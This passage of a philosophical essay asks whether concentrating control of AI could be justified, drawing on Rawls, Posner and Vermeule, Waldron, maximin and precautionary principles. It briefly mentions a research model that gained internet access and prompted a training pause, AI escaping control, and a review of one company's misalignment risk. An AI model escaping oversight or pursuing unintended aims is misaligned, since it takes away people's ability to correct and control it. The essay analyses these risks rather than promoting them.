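A shift of one or two points can decide a close election. That would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't be a constitutional crisis, because rival campaigns can use the same persuasion tools, courts can enforce election law, and voters can remove the winner at the next election. A crisis would require something much worse, such as persuasion so pervasive that citizens could no longer form independent judgments about their government.

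Less drastic remedies also exist. Hackenburg and colleagues' result with the slowed-down AI suggests that a legislature could limit the speed and length of automated campaign messages without restricting their content, much as a chairman limits speaking time. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded on all 60 policy issues when they saw the chatbot's purpose and exact instructions beforehand. Brandeis's remedy of more speech also still has some support. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories but that later corrections reversed the effect.

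The persuasion evidence is a reason to fear concentrated control. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could tilt public debate by choosing which positions those systems promote. When several companies compete, citizens can compare the answers of different systems. Whoever controlled the only such system could use it to persuade citizens that this control should continue.

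A foreign state could cause a true crisis by using AI to disable a country's communications, payment systems and power grid, so that parliament couldn't meet and judges couldn't reach their courts. This would fit Rawls's description of a country overwhelmed from the outside. An AI system that had escaped everyone's control could have the same effect, even if a domestic company had built it. But a rival state that is merely ahead in AI doesn't stop anyone from voting or legislating. In his disarmament example, Rawls assumed a dangerous autocratic rival and still thought democracy had to continue.

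### What governments and companies did in 2026

A pause at OpenAI in 2026 gives some indication of whether existing institutions can respond. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also said that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. So a developer could stop dangerous work for eleven days and then resume it under tighter rules, without anyone restricting a basic liberty. This is evidence that stopping is feasible, but because OpenAI made these decisions itself, it is much weaker evidence that a democracy could make an unwilling company stop.

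Governments mostly issued statements. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, but indicated that this should come before a dedicated British law. US President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September and announced a task force on superintelligence in October. In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation."

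This record doesn't amount to a constitutional crisis, though it may dismay someone who thinks the danger is grave. Both governments could have proposed binding laws, and their legislatures could have passed them. They chose to wait or to regulate lightly, and citizens were free to call this reckless and vote accordingly. A democracy that takes a dangerous risk with AI is in much the same position as Rawls's democracy that gives up its nuclear weapons, because its institutions are working even though their decision may be a terrible mistake.

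### Whether waiting would be too late

The most natural objection is that a society can't safely wait until its institutions have stopped working. By then, there may be nobody with the power to restore them, or the society may be extinct.

Germans are having a version of this argument about whether to ban the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with millions of voters. The court spared the NPD because it was too weak to succeed, but the AfD is not. ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling for immediate proceedings to ban the party before it is too late. Opponents of a ban see the party's size as a reason for caution. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warned that a case could take several years and then fail, and that the Bavarian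 leader Markus Söder feared making the party a martyr. In a poll that May, 47 percent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one. If the lawyers are right, a democracy may have only a few years in which a hostile party is strong enough to ban but not yet strong enough to prevent the ban, and AI could make that period much shorter.

Part of the objection misreads Rawls. His definition covers institutions that can't take the steps needed to preserve themselves, which can be true before they collapse. Suppose intelligence agencies in several countries confirm that an AI-run attack will disable the electrical grid in three days, and the only effective defense requires a law that parliament can't constitutionally pass in less than thirty days. Parliament is still meeting, but its normal procedures are too slow to preserve it. A temporary restriction could then be justified before the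 attack if emergency procedures were also too slow and restricting liberty would help.

Acting early also doesn't require restricting basic liberties early. A working legislature can regulate AI laboratories long before a constitutional crisis. It can put some decisions about AI beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, as a bill of rights does, as long as the limit applies to everyone equally. Officials have to meet Rawls's test only when they want to silence opponents of these measures or take away their votes.

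Officials have also often wrongly believed they could not wait. Congress passed the Sedition Act of 1798, and the courts jailed Debs and the Communist leaders, because people in power believed the country was in serious danger. Rawls thinks none of these situations was a constitutional crisis. A looser test would have allowed many such restrictions, and would probably allow many more if officials could cite a small chance of extinction each time. A defender of the looser test can answer that a hundred false alarms are better than one extinction. That would be a strong answer if each false alarm led to only a few months of censorship, but after a false alarm about AI, a sole controller might never give up its power.

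Rawls's test could be disastrous in one remaining case. Suppose most voters in a rich democracy insist on building a system that independent experts, after long and open debate, give a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. The courts find no constitutional ground to stop it, and the next election comes too late. Under Rawls's test, the government may not silence the system's supporters or set aside their votes, because every institution is working as it should. Rawls's disarmament example suggests that he would accept this, but the voters in that example were mainly risking their own country, while these voters would be risking the lives of billions of people who had no vote. In his lecture, Rawls treats society as closed and doesn't consider what those people could justly do to stop the voters.

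## Balancing liberty against security, and who bears the loss

Many lawyers and politicians would find Rawls's test for emergencies too rigid. They treat liberty and security as goods that a government has to balance, so citizens should expect to give up some liberty when danger grows. Governments often defended new police powers this way after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and someone could defend concentrated control of AI the same way without mentioning Rawls.

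### The security-liberty frontier

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that a government should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency and that judges shouldn't second-guess its security policy.

They borrow the idea of a Pareto frontier from welfare economics. On a graph with security on one axis and liberty on the other, each possible set of policies is a point. The frontier joins the points from which nobody can increase one good without reducing the other. A country inside the frontier can still gain more of one without losing any of the other. If airliners fly with unlocked cockpit doors, for example, locking them makes passengers safer and takes away nobody's freedom. Once a government has made every such improvement, it can increase security further only by reducing liberty.

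A country's best position on the frontier between liberty and security depends on how much safety it gets for the liberty it gives up. Suppose the police would have to search a million bags at railway stations to prevent one death in quiet times, but only ten thousand during a bombing campaign. Each search during the campaign would be just as intrusive but a hundred times as useful. A sensible government would search more bags during the campaign and fewer once it was over.

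In extracts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), Posner and Vermeule define a "rational" and "well-functioning" government as one that makes no systematic errors of thinking, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to increase security at the start. Although they don't claim that real governments always meet this standard, they argue that judges should accept any policy that has a rational basis, because judges know less about security than officials do and are just as likely to panic.

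They also discuss the worry that a majority will make itself safer at a minority's expense. They answer that a selfish majority could just as easily choose too much liberty. If bombers attacked only one city, for instance, voters elsewhere might reject searches that would mainly protect its residents. AI could produce the same problem on a larger scale, since today's voters enjoy the benefits of fast progress while foreigners and later generations share the danger.

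Critics point out that many policies lie inside the frontier, where security can be increased without reducing liberty. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that this is entirely consistent with the tradeoff thesis, which he says should be common ground. He is right, but a person can then accept the thesis and still oppose every restriction a government proposes, on the ground that the government has not yet made all such improvements. The case for deferring to the government must also assume that governments rarely miss them.

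Macdonald (2009) shows in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* that Posner and Vermeule assume greater security generally requires less liberty. They argue that if a different policy would increase both, civil liberties groups and security groups would campaign for it together, but such coalitions hardly ever form. Macdonald replies that, by their own account, civil libertarians sometimes panic and oppose measures that are good for liberty, so a coalition might fail to form even when a policy that would increase both liberty and security exists.

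Macdonald also gives examples of neglected security. In 2004, officials inspected only 5 percent of the roughly nine million shipping containers that entered the United States. Posner and Vermeule would answer that inspections cost money. Macdonald accepts that this money has other uses, but he points out that governments do spend more when a threat grows. By early 2006, the Bush administration claimed to have more than tripled spending on homeland security outside the defense budget. A government worried about AI could likewise pay for more safety research and better-guarded data centers before asking anyone to give up a vote.

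### A trade-off and a pair of scales

The word "balance" often suggests a pair of scales, with liberty in one pan and security in the other. Macdonald distinguishes this image from a trade-off, in which more of one good means less of the other. On scales, one pan can gain weight without the other losing any, so there are many ways to make them level. He thinks Judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, confused the two when he wrote that the 2001 attacks had upset the balance and that the remedy was to narrow some rights.

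Macdonald's example starts with twelve units of liberty and twelve of security, each worth one unit of welfare. After an attack, people need more security to be as well off as before, so each unit of security is worth only half a unit of welfare. The table shows the result and three ways to balance the scales again. The first two are Macdonald's, and the third applies his point that the image of a scale can favor a loss of liberty with no gain in security.

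| Change after the attack | Units of liberty | Units of security | Welfare from liberty | Welfare from security | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Trade four units of liberty for four of security | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Add twelve units of security | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Give up six units of liberty for nothing | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The trade balances the scales but leaves people worse off than if the government had done nothing. Throwing away half their liberty would do the same. Judged by balance, even a measure that increased liberty without reducing security would be a mistake, because liberty already outweighed security. Macdonald concludes that the image of scales is useless for analysis, and it is hard to disagree.

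This criticism doesn't refute Posner and Vermeule's frontier model. A government that followed the model would refuse the trade in the table, since it gives up four units of welfare from liberty to gain two from security. But a minister who says only that a new danger has upset the balance hasn't yet given a reason to restrict anything. She has to show that the restriction would make people safer, and by enough to justify the loss of liberty.

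### Waldron's objections

Jeremy Waldron's essay *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) questions the idea of balancing liberty against security. One of his objections is that balancing assumes liberty should fall when danger rises, yet many people think of a right as a limit on what a government may do to someone for the general benefit. On that view, a larger benefit isn't automatically a reason to shrink the right. A country that refuses to imprison people without proof adopted that rule knowing that some guilty people would go free. Defenders of balancing often answer that the victims of an attack have rights too. As Macdonald notes, this raises difficult questions about what to do when rights conflict, and the idea of balance doesn't help to answer them.

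Waldron also doubts that lost liberty reliably brings security. Frightened people want their government to do something, and a harsh measure may satisfy them whether or not it works. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI obtained permission to monitor Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and then admitted that no real evidence linked him to the attack. Zedner (2014) reports in *Terrorizing Criminal Law* that Britain arrested 1,963 people for terrorism offenses in roughly the decade after September 2001 and convicted 246 of terrorism-related offenses. Some of the other arrests may have disrupted real plots, but the figures don't show how many.

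Even an effective security measure can create a new danger by giving the state more power to hurt people. Waldron cites John Locke, who mocked those who would accept an absolute ruler for protection from their neighbors. Locke said they take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Zedner gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man whom London police shot dead in July 2005 while hunting for bombers.

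Waldron's most important objection is that the loss of liberty is unevenly distributed. When a government detains terrorism suspects, most citizens lose almost nothing, while a few people, often from ethnic minorities, lose a great deal. It is therefore misleading to say that "we" must give up some liberty for "our" security, as though each person were choosing how much of each to have. Zedner quotes Waldron's conclusion that the balance is really between a minority's interests and those of the whole community.

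In his later work Waldron applies the same point to security itself. A government can make some people safer by making others less safe, so total security may rise while the people the government detains become less secure. He asks whether security is something to maximize or more like a basic right that everyone should have to some minimum degree. He also considers a white American who feels safe because she knows the police are unlikely to mistake her for a terrorist. He suggests that she has lost something too, because her sense of safety now depends on her ethnicity rather than her citizenship.

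### Foreign nationals in Belmarsh

In late 2001 the British Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely, without trial, if he suspected them of being international terrorists and couldn't deport them, often because they risked torture at home. The government held several of them in Belmarsh prison in London. To detain them without trial, it had to suspend part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which a state may do only in a war or a public emergency "threatening the life of the nation," and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

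The detainees' challenge, *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 2004. Eight of the nine judges ruled against the government. Macdonald reports that most of them thought the existence of an emergency was mainly a political judgment, so they accepted that there was one, though three had doubts. Only Lord Hoffmann denied that an emergency existed.

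The government lost because it believed that some British nationals posed the same kind of threat as the foreign suspects, but hadn't asked for power to lock them up. Baroness Hale reasoned that if the country could manage without detaining its own nationals, "it cannot be necessary to lock up the foreigners." The court also found that the law discriminated unjustifiably.

The judges compared how the government treated two groups who posed the same kind of danger. They could do so without secret intelligence or their own estimate of how likely an attack was, even though Posner and Vermeule had argued that judges lack the information to correct a government's security policy.

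Macdonald uses the case as evidence that governments miss chances to increase liberty without reducing security, since he argues that the law restricted liberty without making anyone safer. He attributes this to fear of blame, because ministers said after the ruling that they didn't want to be accused of doing too little if an attack succeeded. The explanation is plausible, but the case doesn't quite prove his point. The court rejected the claim that detention was strictly necessary, but detaining some dangerous people might still reduce the risk a little, even if others remain free.

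The case is better evidence for Waldron's point about distribution. The detainees had no votes, and the law didn't threaten the citizens who did. Cole makes the same observation in *David Cole Replies* about the United States, where even legal noncitizen residents can't vote. The British ruling didn't free the men immediately, since the courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. In 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and other limits on any suspect, British or foreign. These were still harsh, but legislators chose something milder than prison once the law had to cover people like their own voters.

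### Who was willing to give up rights during the pandemic

Almost everyone faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues gathered about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. In the main question, people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis to protect the health of society, and an answer of 6 or more counted as willing. Early in the pandemic about 61 percent of Americans were willing, compared with more than 80 percent of people in China and 42 percent in Japan.

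Fear for their health made people more willing to sacrifice rights. To test whether fear was the cause, Alsan and colleagues first used changes in local COVID deaths. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in health fears raised people's willingness to sacrifice their own rights by 10.5 percentage points and their willingness to let the government control the media by 17.4 points. They also ran an experiment in which they showed a random half of participants how fast the disease could spread and how it could overwhelm hospitals. The resulting fear raised willingness to sacrifice rights by about 16 points and increased support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures.

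The first result partly supports Posner and Vermeule, since people gave more weight to safety when more of their neighbors were dying. The experiment is less comforting because a few screens of information changed how much liberty people would give up, and if control of AI were concentrated, whoever held it would have most of the information about the danger.

Willingness to sacrifice rights also depended on social position. People in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than those in the richest quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. The gap between richer and poorer people appeared in every country in the weekly survey except Spain. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans, although COVID was hitting Black communities especially hard. Differences in fear of the disease don't explain these gaps.

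Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans remember a long struggle for equal rights and have few other routes to political power such as lobbying and donations. The survey can't confirm this explanation, because general distrust of government might produce the same answers. It also measured what people said they would give up, which may differ from what a government would take. Still, an overall majority in favor of a restriction can conceal opposition among the people who have most to fear from it.

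### Rawls's different complaint

A fairer distribution of gains and losses would answer much of Waldron's criticism but not Rawls's, since the priority of liberty holds even when the same people gain and lose. If every citizen were willing to sell her vote for a higher income, Rawls would still have a reason to stop her, while someone who simply weighs liberty against other goods would have no obvious reason to.

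Rawls treats safety differently from income because a restriction that protects people from violence can fall under his exception. He could accept a curfew during a bombing campaign if it made everyone's liberties more secure, but would give no weight to its effect on the economy. Posner and Vermeule's government, which aims at total welfare, would count the curfew's effects on both security and the economy.

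The 2001 detention law would fail Rawls's test that unequal restrictions must be acceptable to those left with less liberty. Someone imagining herself as a detainee could ask why British suspects remained free, and the government had no good answer. It might argue that a theory of equal citizenship doesn't cover foreigners, and Rawls offers little help in answering that argument because his 1981 lecture treats society as closed. The European Convention does cover foreigners, because it protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction.

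### Who would lose and gain from concentrated control

No survey or court case shows who would bear the losses from concentrated control of AI, so this has to be inferred from the arrangement itself. Concentrated control would take political liberty from far more people than the detention law did. If the United States government controlled AI, Americans might still hold elections that influenced its decisions. The other 96 percent of humanity would have no vote on a technology that could kill them or govern their lives, much like the foreigners held in Belmarsh under a law made by other people's representatives. If a company controlled AI, most Americans would have no vote either.

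The benefits might be shared more evenly than in counterterrorism. Nobody can exclude a foreigner or a dissident from humanity's survival, so a lower risk of extinction helps everyone alive. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and this is the best answer defenders of concentrated control have to Waldron. But Waldron is wary of calling security a public good even in national defense. Even if everyone in a country benefits when its enemies don't attack, they may not all be equally safe.

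Concentrated control of AI would lower everyone's risk of extinction, but the new danger from the controller would fall mainly on its critics, unpopular minorities and people in rival countries. If, in a population of 1,000, this control lowers each person's risk of death by one percentage point but raises the risk of life imprisonment for 20 dissidents by 30 percentage points, the expected result is ten fewer deaths and six more life sentences. Even if a life sentence is as bad as death, a government that judges policies by total welfare will approve. Yet 980 people become safer and lose only their political liberty, while each dissident also takes on a 30-point higher risk of life in prison in return for a one-point lower risk of death.

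Enforcement would also be uneven. Inspectors looking for forbidden AI projects would probably question foreign-born engineers more often than most people, and any surveillance would raise the same problem. The controller would also go on building the systems that it forbade everyone else to build. Baroness Hale's reasoning applies here too, because a controller that says these systems are too dangerous for others has to explain why they are safe in its own hands. One possible explanation is that a single developer has no competitors to race against and can go slowly, whereas the British government had no comparable reason for treating foreign suspects differently. But people outside the controlling group would need some way to check that it was going slowly.

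### The harm of refusing

Balancers can reply that refusing a restriction also distributes harm. If a government declines to search bags and a bomb goes off, the harm falls on passengers, who no more consented to it than the detainees consented to prison. Counting only the people the state injures leaves out those it fails to protect, and with AI those unprotected people could include everyone. In a disaster short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, poor people would probably suffer most, because they have the worst hospitals and the least chance to isolate themselves. A rule that protects the liberty of a few thousand engineers but leads to the deaths of millions of poor people hardly benefits the disadvantaged.

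The reply works against anyone who would refuse every trade of liberty for security, but neither Waldron's complaint about distribution nor Rawls's rule requires that. Both allow restrictions that also bind the people who impose them, such as safety tests with no exemption for the government's own AI projects. Nobody would lose the right to vote under such restrictions, though the burden would still be uneven, since most people don't train AI systems.

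The pandemic surveys also make it difficult to speak for the disadvantaged in this way. Black Americans were in greater danger from COVID than White Americans, yet were less willing to give up their rights. They might have been mistaken about their own interests, and people who refuse a restriction can endanger others as well as themselves. But anyone who defends concentrated control for the sake of the people most at risk should at least ask whether those people want it, and they would have no vote under it.

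## Choosing principles for the worst case

Unlike people answering a survey, the parties in Rawls's original position don't know whether the citizens they represent are rich or poor, popular or despised, so none of them can knowingly shift a danger onto somebody else. Rawls suggests that they compare principles of justice by the worst position each could leave a citizen in. A defender of concentrated control may think this helps their case, since human extinction looks like the worst possible outcome.

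### The maximin rule

The decision rule behind this suggestion is maximin, from the Latin for "the greatest of the least." Someone who follows it chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls illustrates it with a person who must choose among three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances she is in. The table gives her gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

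| Decision | Circumstance A | Circumstance B | Circumstance C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Under maximin she makes the third decision, which earns her at least $500, while either of the others could lose her money. But suppose she knows that C has a probability of 90 percent, and A and B have 5 percent each. The second decision would then earn her $1,255 on average and the third only $775, but she would still make the third if she followed maximin.

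Rawls says that maximin is generally unsuitable for choices under uncertainty. He borrows from the economist William Fellner three conditions that make it sensible:

- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- The option with the best worst result guarantees her something she can accept, so she cares little about gaining more.
- The other options could lead to results she would find intolerable.

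Rawls thinks the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. The parties can't estimate how likely the citizen they represent is to belong to an unpopular religion. Rawls's two principles protect her if she does, and utilitarianism might not.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties also can't renegotiate the principles later, and everything else in a citizen's life will depend on them. Even a citizen who enjoys taking risks would want her representative to be careful, because she might otherwise grow up in a repressive society where she could take few risks.

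In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls rests the argument mainly on the acceptable guarantee and the intolerable alternatives. He gives the lack of probabilities a minor role, partly to avoid disputes about what probability is. He says the argument works if the parties' estimates are fairly unreliable and the other two conditions hold strongly.

### Harsanyi's objection

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi had used a thought experiment much like the original position, but he drew utilitarian conclusions from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) asks the reader to imagine living in New York and getting two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death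 in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying, however unlikely a crash is.

Harsanyi calls this a failure of continuity, because a tiny probability ought to have a tiny influence on the choice. Someone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, since there is always some chance of being killed. In the job seeker's case, suppose death is worth 0, the poor job 99 and the excellent job 100. If the chance of a crash is *p*, flying to the excellent job is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than 99 whenever *p* is below 1 percent, and the chance of a crash on a real flight is far lower.

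He allows that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but only where maximizing expected utility would do about equally well. The table Rawls uses to illustrate maximin partly supports this. A utilitarian who treated its three circumstances as equally likely would choose the third decision, which is also the maximin choice, because its average gain is $633, against $433 for each of the others.

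Harsanyi argues that if the parties in the original position have no reason to think one position in society more likely than another, they should give each the same probability. They would then choose the principle with the highest average utility. The Stanford entry replies that it would be reckless to stake a person's basic liberties on an assumption that rests only on ignorance. The assumption is also harder to apply to kinds of society than to people, who can be counted. Someone could give freedom a probability of one-third by dividing the possible outcomes of AI into extinction, despotism and freedom, or one-half by dividing them into catastrophe and freedom, with no evidence about AI to support either number.

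Rawls answers in the *Restatement* that he never proposed maximin as a general rule and that Harsanyi is right to call such a proposal irrational. They disagree only about the original position. This answer defends Rawls's use of maximin but makes the rule harder to apply to AI policy. A government deciding who may train AI systems knows its own history, has some evidence about the danger, and can change its mind next year, whereas the parties in the original position choose principles of justice for all time behind a veil of ignorance. The defender of concentrated control therefore needs a separate argument for using maximin in ordinary politics.

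### Gardiner and Sunstein on precaution

Environmental philosophers have argued this way about the precautionary principle, which says, roughly, that a lack of scientific certainty shouldn't stop people from preventing serious harm. Critics complain that the principle is vague and would forbid almost everything. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner answers them by applying Rawls's three conditions to policy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he adds a fourth, that people should consider only "realistic" outcomes, so a government needn't prepare for every disaster someone can imagine.

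Gardiner's everyday example is a homeowner who buys insurance because she can afford the modest premium but couldn't bear to lose her house. He thinks the principle also fits climate change, where disagreements about precautions are mostly about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures people's judgments about such cases, and that a collection of practices from navigation does better. Even so, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) say in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change…* that philosophers increasingly advocate a precautionary principle specifically for possible catastrophes.

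The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also defends a limited form of precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because precautions create dangers too. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, whose smoke kills people. But Sunstein accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases in which officials can describe a catastrophe but can't say how probable it is. They may then concentrate on preventing the worst outcome, provided they also consider the precautions' costs and any new dangers they bring.

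Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply precaution to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the possibility of extinction already gives states a duty under international law to regulate AI development, based partly on the right to life. A duty to regulate is much weaker than permission for one body to take control. On Sunstein's view, anyone who argues for such permission has to count permanent despotism among the dangers that the precaution creates.

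### How reliable the probabilities are

Economists call a situation in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities "Knightian uncertainty," after Frank Knight. *‘We simply do not know’* mentions that some people appear to see the risk of catastrophe from AI this way. Whether they are right depends partly on what the existing probability estimates measure.

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out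 misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's judgment concerns catastrophe, but it applies only to one company's models at one time and doesn't cover misuse or a seizure of power.

The best-known forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

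These forecasts estimate when such AI will arrive, not whether it will cause extinction. A person could expect it next year and also expect it to be safe. Let *c* be the chance that AI of this kind arrives by a certain date, and *k* the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The risk from this source is *c* × *k*. The forecasts concern slightly different events and dates, but together they suggest that *c* is between 20 and 65 percent. They don't estimate *k*. If reasonable people put *k* anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, the risk is between 0.2 and 32.5 percent, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about *k*.

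The capability forecasts still matter because METR's reassurance depended on the models' limits. If the AI Futures Project is right, those limits may soon disappear, and safety would then depend on safeguards that METR doubted were adequate. If Erdil is right, researchers probably have longer to improve them. Surveys of experts don't settle the question. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which over a third of researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but that doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

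Rawls's condition about probabilities largely holds for AI. Evaluators' published tests provide some evidence, but nobody has a secure estimate of *k*. The defender must also account for uncertainty about whether a sole controller would refuse to give up power. The chance of that is at least as hard to estimate, and no evaluator can test for it in a sandbox.

### Extinction and permanent despotism

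In dispersed development, several companies and states build advanced AI under ordinary laws. This could end in extinction if one of them loses control of a system. Concentrated control could end in permanent despotism, or in extinction if the controller's AI fails. The table simplifies the choice by listing only the best and worst outcomes.

| Arrangement | Best outcome | Worst outcome if the controller's AI can't fail | Worst outcome if it can fail |
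|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed development | People survive with their liberties | Extinction | Extinction |
| Concentrated control | People survive and regain their liberties | Permanent despotism | Extinction |

If the controller's AI can fail, extinction is the worst outcome under both arrangements, so maximin cannot rank one above the other. This would be true even if concentrated control cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to one in a million. Harsanyi's complaint about continuity applies here too, but now it counts against the defender. She hoped maximin would let her argue from how bad extinction is without defending any probabilities, but under maximin she also can't count the lower risk of extinction in her proposal's favor, though that may be its greatest advantage.

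She could argue that Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes the controller's failure. She would then have to show that failure isn't a credible possibility, not just that it's less likely because a controller without competitors could go more slowly. METR's review suggests that failure is a credible possibility, since a controller would presumably start with much the same imperfect methods as today's companies.

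Breaking the tie is possible but doesn't help her much. Harsanyi notes that when the worst-off members of two societies do equally well, Rawls's rule is to compare the second-worst-off. Applied to outcomes, this rule would set extinction aside and compare the next-worst possibilities. Under concentrated control, that is probably permanent despotism. Dispersed development might also end in despotism if one competitor defeated the rest, and then the tie would remain. If the law could reliably prevent such a victory, the rule would favor dispersed development.

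If the controller's AI really can't fail, maximin can rank the options, but the ranking depends on whether death is worse than subjugation, which maximin doesn't determine. By Porter and Gibbons's definition, extinction and permanent despotism are both existential catastrophes. If the parties cared only about the two moral powers, these outcomes would be equally bad and there would be another tie.

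Most people do care about other things, and would rather live under a mild dictator than die. But anyone using maximin has to consider the worst despotism that could realistically occur. That might include lifelong imprisonment and torture, with machines that prevent escape and revolt. Some people would prefer death to this.

It also matters whom the parties represent. Porter and Gibbons point out that the parties represent members of one actual generation, not everyone who might exist. On that view, nobody in the original position speaks for people who would never be born after an extinction. The worst-off people in an extinction would be those who died in it, perhaps small children. Under permanent despotism, they would be people who spent their whole lives as the ruler's victims. Maximin takes no account of how many people are in each position or how many generations suffer, so the parties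 would have to compare one short life with one terrible one, and reasonable people could disagree about which is worse.

More seriously, neither concentrated control nor dispersed development offers an acceptable guarantee, which is one of the two conditions the *Restatement* relies on. In the original position, the parties can fall back on a society that protects everyone's basic liberties. Under concentrated control, a citizen's liberties depend on what the controller decides, and dispersed development can't guarantee her survival. Rawls concedes that people sometimes can't avoid putting their basic freedoms at risk. He denies that this is true of the original position, but it may well be true of the AI transition.

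One candidate for an acceptable guarantee is a law that halts the most dangerous projects and binds everyone equally. If it worked, it would resemble Gardiner's insurance, since people would give up some benefits to keep their lives and liberties. But a person dying of a disease that AI might cure would care a great deal about those benefits. The halt also wouldn't guarantee anything if a rival state could secretly break it, so its value as a precaution again depends on probabilities, in this case how likely it is to hold.

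A less extreme rule might suit the defender better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution is better based on the view that bad outcomes deserve extra attention, even when their probabilities are known, than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. It also develops versions of this view that give worst cases more attention without ignoring other outcomes. A simple rule of this sort scores each option as *wM* + (1 − *w*)*E*, where *M* is the value of its worst outcome, *E* its expected value and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. If both arrangements could end in extinction, *M* is the same for each and their scores differ only through *E*. The defender can then count a large fall in extinction risk in her favor, but she must also estimate the added chance of despotism.

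### Porter and Gibbons on political experiments

Porter and Gibbons base their argument against requiring equal political liberty on three "pathologies" of democracy (voter ignorance, voter irrationality and short-termism) rather than on maximin. Ignorant voters support bad policies, which gives legislators a reason to adopt them. Porter and Gibbons give the example of COVID-19, which they think could have become an existential catastrophe if it had been much deadlier. Most democracies, and most existing nondemocracies, would in their view have been terribly unprepared for it.

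These weaknesses matter because existential risks are mostly remote, individually improbable and hard to understand. A politician gains little by preparing for an asteroid that may arrive in a million years. The risk from AI is also hard to understand, but it may be less remote. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the critical period could begin before the next American presidential election. Politicians now in office might have to live with the results of their decisions, which gives them more reason to act than they have with asteroids. Ignorance and bias would still be serious problems.

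Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man called Forrest, who has a few minutes to bet on several horse races. He hasn't seen most of the horses, but he sees a colt limp past with three legs in casts. He has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race, even though the other horses might be in worse shape. Similarly, the parties know that democracy has defects and that societies have tried only a few of the possible political systems, so they have reason to doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk.

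Porter and Gibbons propose "political experimentalism," which would let societies try systems without equal votes. One such system is epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more political power. Another is lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot make the laws without having to worry about re-election. Rawls already leaves open whether a just society should have private ownership or socialism, because the answer depends on the society's history and circumstances. Porter and Gibbons think the same may be true of how political power is distributed.

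Autocracy remains unjust on their view, and they leave open whether the parties should reject equal political liberty all things considered. Any political inequality would also have to benefit the people with less power.

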